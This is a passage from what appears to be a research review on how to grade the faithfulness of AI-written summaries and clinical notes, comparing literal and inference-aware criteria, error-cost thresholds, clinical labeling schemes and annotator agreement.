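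Developers can also reduce the incentive without changing the criterion. Pham and colleagues tried a reward that gives credit only for sentences that are supported, not copied and not empty. They tested it on four models and five datasets. In the median case, the error rate among self-written sentences fell by 38% and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human annotators confirmed a smaller drop in one setting, from 33.2% to 24.8% unsupported sentences. However, the method detects copying by matching runs of at least five words, so a close paraphrase counts as original. The trained models also declined fewer questions, even when the passages contained no answer.

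For some uses copying is no fault at all. A lawyer who asks what a contract says may prefer the contract's own words.

### The case for accepting inference

The argument for an inference-aware criterion is that people make inferences whenever they read, and a useful summary states some of those inferences for them. Clinical notes are a good test because doctors are expected to interpret what patients tell them.

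Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, compared literal and inference-aware grading on notes that a language model wrote from 100 medical consultations. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. In their worked example, a patient has burning stomach pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen daily for six months. The doctor orders tests and never diagnoses the cause, but the note lists peptic ulcer disease. A literal grader flagged that diagnosis, while an inference-aware grader accepted it.

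Across all the notes, the literal grader flagged 35.2% of claims on average, the inference-aware grader 9.1% and human annotators 10.4%. This looks like strong support for accepting inference, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Five of the ten claims on which the graders disagree in the worked example are translations, such as "emesis" for vomiting or the generic name of a drug for its brand name. A criterion that allowed paraphrase and forbade inference would accept them too.
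- The inference-aware grader could also consult medical reference data, and its instructions made "hallucinated" the verdict of last resort. Either could have lowered the rate.
- Similar averages don't show that the grader and the humans flagged the same claims.

The worked example also shows how an inference-aware grader can accept plausible additions that the transcript doesn't support. The grader accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" under a rule that allows such phrases if the patient's vital signs are normal, but nobody mentions vital signs in the transcript. It accepted "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" because that is standard care, although the doctor never suggested it. Unlike a diagnosis, which interprets what the patient said, the referral adds a plan that a later reader of the note would wrongly assume the doctor had made.

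Both graders rejected two invented details, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither detail appears in the note as printed. The printed note does give the patient's age as 54 and a smoking history of "15 pack-year", although the transcript contains no age and no number of cigarettes. The published comparison doesn't include either grader's verdict on the age or smoking history, so it is weak evidence that the more lenient grader still catches invented details.

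Fox and colleagues' audit gives another reason to worry about leniency. Their search for errors in the scribes' notes produced thousands of candidates. Language models then reviewed each one, under instructions to dismiss it if there was any defensible reason to, for example because the note made a defensible inference. On a sample of 1,295 candidates, one model confirmed 9.3% under this instruction and 79.0% when told to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The change raised the share of notes with at least one confirmed error from 27.8% to 96.5%.

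Fox and colleagues don't claim that either standard is the right one. Two clinicians who didn't know the reviewing models' verdicts judged 13 candidates that the models had rated important but dismissed, and called all 13 genuine failures. "Defensible" may therefore be too generous a test for clinical notes. But the sample is small, and the recorded reasons for dismissal include documentation conventions and triviality, so the result is weak evidence about inference in particular.

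The other objection is that "reasonable" means different things to different readers. In *SimInter* (2026), three graduate students judged whether interviews with simulated film viewers supported 105 claims about those viewers' tastes. One marked 69% of the claims as fully supported, another 42% and the third 25%. The strictest seems to have required nearly the same words as the interview, while the others accepted paraphrase.

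That example is a problem for both sides. The annotators disagreed about how literal the evidence had to be, so a literal criterion needs a precise definition too. Supporters of inference can reply that naming the reader and giving examples would reduce disagreement about the standard. That would help, but a grader could still accept the referral if its examples treated standard care as something a reader may assume.

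### Comparing the costs of errors

Much of the disagreement comes from different views of which error is worse. Suppose a claim has probability p of being unsupported. If the grader accepts it, the expected cost is p × C(miss). If the grader rejects it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Rejection is cheaper when

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If the two errors are equally bad, the limit is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 100 times as bad, the limit is about 1%.

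A hypothetical set of 1,000 inferred claims shows why the limit matters. The probability of being unsupported is 2% for 600 of the claims, 15% for 300, and 60% for 100. A false alarm carries a penalty of 1, and a miss carries a penalty of 10.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every inference | 0 | 117 | 1,170 |
| Reject every inference | 883 | 0 | 883 |
| Reject if p is above 50% | 40 | 57 | 610 |
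| Reject if p is above 9% | 295 | 12 | 415 |

Rejecting every inference gives a lower error penalty here than accepting every one, but both penalties are at least twice that of the 9% limit. That limit suits a grader that decides which claims a person should check. It is a poor choice for a published score, because 295 of its 400 rejections are false alarms and the score would be much too low without a correction.

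The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If a grader estimates a 5% chance that each claim in a group is unsupported, but people find 15% of them unsupported, the grader will accept claims that it should reject. A team can check for this by comparing the grader's probabilities with human labels.

The kind of harm a miss does also matters. In a search assistant, an inference usually does harm only if it is wrong, so p is the probability that the conclusion is false, given the source. The reader who was 95% sure the fire closed the Leeds plant should accept the claim unless a miss does more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. In a witness statement or a record of who ordered a treatment, even a true inference can do harm, because later readers will think someone said it. For that use, p is the probability that the source doesn't state the claim. This is close to 1 for most inferences,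 so a literal criterion makes sense almost regardless of how the harm from a miss compares with the harm from a false alarm.

### How clinical schemes label inference

Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* comes from another company that sells software for drafting clinical notes. It sorts claims into five categories according to how well the transcript supports them:

- **Directly supported:** the claim matches the transcript with no meaningful assumptions.
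- **Reasonable inference:** other interpretations are highly unlikely, and most clinicians would confidently infer the same thing.
- **Questionable inference:** the claim is plausible, but so are other interpretations, and most clinicians wouldn't be confident.
- **Unmentioned:** the transcript gives no indication that the claim is true.
- **Contradiction:** the claim conflicts with the transcript.

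In Abridge's example of a reasonable inference, a clinician and a patient discuss continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, and the note mentions diabetes. Doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions, such as polycystic ovary syndrome, so a cautious clinician might call the inference questionable. Abridge acknowledges that clinicians may disagree about such cases.

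A separate scale rates how much harm a claim without direct support could do. The harm is major if the claim would probably affect care for the worse or has a real chance of causing substantial harm, moderate if some effect on care is plausible, and minimal if there is little or no effect. Rating severity separately lets a grader set a lower limit on the chance of error when an error would do more harm. For example, an inference with a 5% chance of being wrong might pass if it is about a patient's job and the limit is 50%, but would fail if it is about a drug dose and the limit is 1%.

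Abridge reports that its detector caught 97% of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. The benchmark draws on more than 10,000 realistic consultations and includes claims altered to make them unsupported. Abridge doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which matters because a detector that flagged every claim would catch 100% of the unsupported ones. It also doesn't say whether questionable inferences count as unsupported in this test, or how often clinicians agree on the five categories.

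Other clinical schemes treat inference differently. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) count inference as a type of hallucination, alongside fabrication, transformation and misattribution.

| Scheme | Treatment of inference |
|---|---|
| *AgenticSum* | Not entailed |
| Gupta and colleagues | A type of hallucination |
| Abridge | Two categories, reasonable and questionable |
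| Fox and colleagues | A reason to dismiss an alleged error, if defensible |
| Vachhani and colleagues | Supported, if medically reasonable |

The two schemes in the table that label inference separately both come from companies that sell clinical documentation software, including Suki AI, where Gupta and colleagues work. Fox and colleagues' audit is independent of the scribe companies, but they used inference only as a reason to dismiss errors, so the audit can't show how often the notes contain reasonable inferences.

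Gupta and colleagues give some evidence of how well clinicians agree. Three clinicians checked 1,878 sentences in 40 expert-written reference notes and marked 44 as hallucinated. A reviewer then rechecked every sentence on which the clinicians and the automatic grader disagreed, and the count rose to 102. The reviewer could see the grader's output, which may have influenced the result. When another clinician independently relabelled ten of the notes, agreement on whether a sentence was hallucinated was only 0.41 (kappa).

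### Reporting the kind of support

A grader could label each claim as explicitly supported, inferred or dependent on outside knowledge, and let the user decide which labels to accept. Sarkar and colleagues want to show readers such labels, and VeriGray already has them.

Ding and colleagues tested a simple version of this on VeriGray by accepting only the sentences that a grader labelled explicitly supported. When the grader was GPT-5 with access to the web pages the annotators had collected, this rule accepted over 60% of the sentences, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. A user who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm could accept them all, since 4% is below the 9% limit. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the limit is 1%, and a person would have to check even these sentences.

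The other labels are less dependable. Graders labelled most knowledge-dependent sentences as faithful, so a user who chose to hide claims based on outside knowledge would still see most of them.

More labels also give people more to disagree about. The next table compares agreement on all the labels with agreement after merging them into two groups, acceptable and unacceptable. In *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026), a grader and one annotator judged claims that models had made about a user from three known facts, using the labels grounded, reasonable, stereotype and fabricated. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compared clinical claims with the quotations offered as evidence for them, using the labels fully supported, partially supported and neither. Its merged figures were calculated for this report from the published counts.

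| Study | Who is compared | Labels | Agreement on all labels | Agreement on two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SimInter* | Pairs of people | 4 | 46–70% | 89–93% |
| Sun and colleagues | One person and a grader | 4 | 90% | 95% |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Two people and a grader, in pairs | 3 | 89–91% | 96–97% |

The extra labels lowered agreement by four to seven points in two of the studies and by 19 to 44 points in *SimInter*. Annotators for *SimInter* had no practice round and no instructions on how much evidence "supported" required. Sun and colleagues define a reasonable claim as one that goes a single common-sense step beyond the facts. A definition like that may limit the drop in agreement, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

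Merging the labels in *SimInter* also helped less than it seems. The range of kappa between pairs of annotators fell from 0.19–0.43 with four labels to 0.11–0.37 with two. Almost every claim fell into the acceptable group, so the annotators would often have agreed by chance.

Whether separate labels make a grader more accurate may depend on how the user combines them. Gupta and colleagues tested this with a different kind of error, text in the wrong section of a clinical note. They compared one general question with several narrow ones, such as whether a test result appeared under the physical examination. With equally detailed prompts, the narrow checks separated faulty notes from clean ones better, raising Youden's J by 0.19 to 0.26 on three models. But when any one narrow check could fail the whole note, their false alarms added up, and the general question did better on all three models.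 If faithfulness grading works the same way, separate labels would help a reader who checks individual claims, but a team that needs one verdict per text might do better to ask for it directly.
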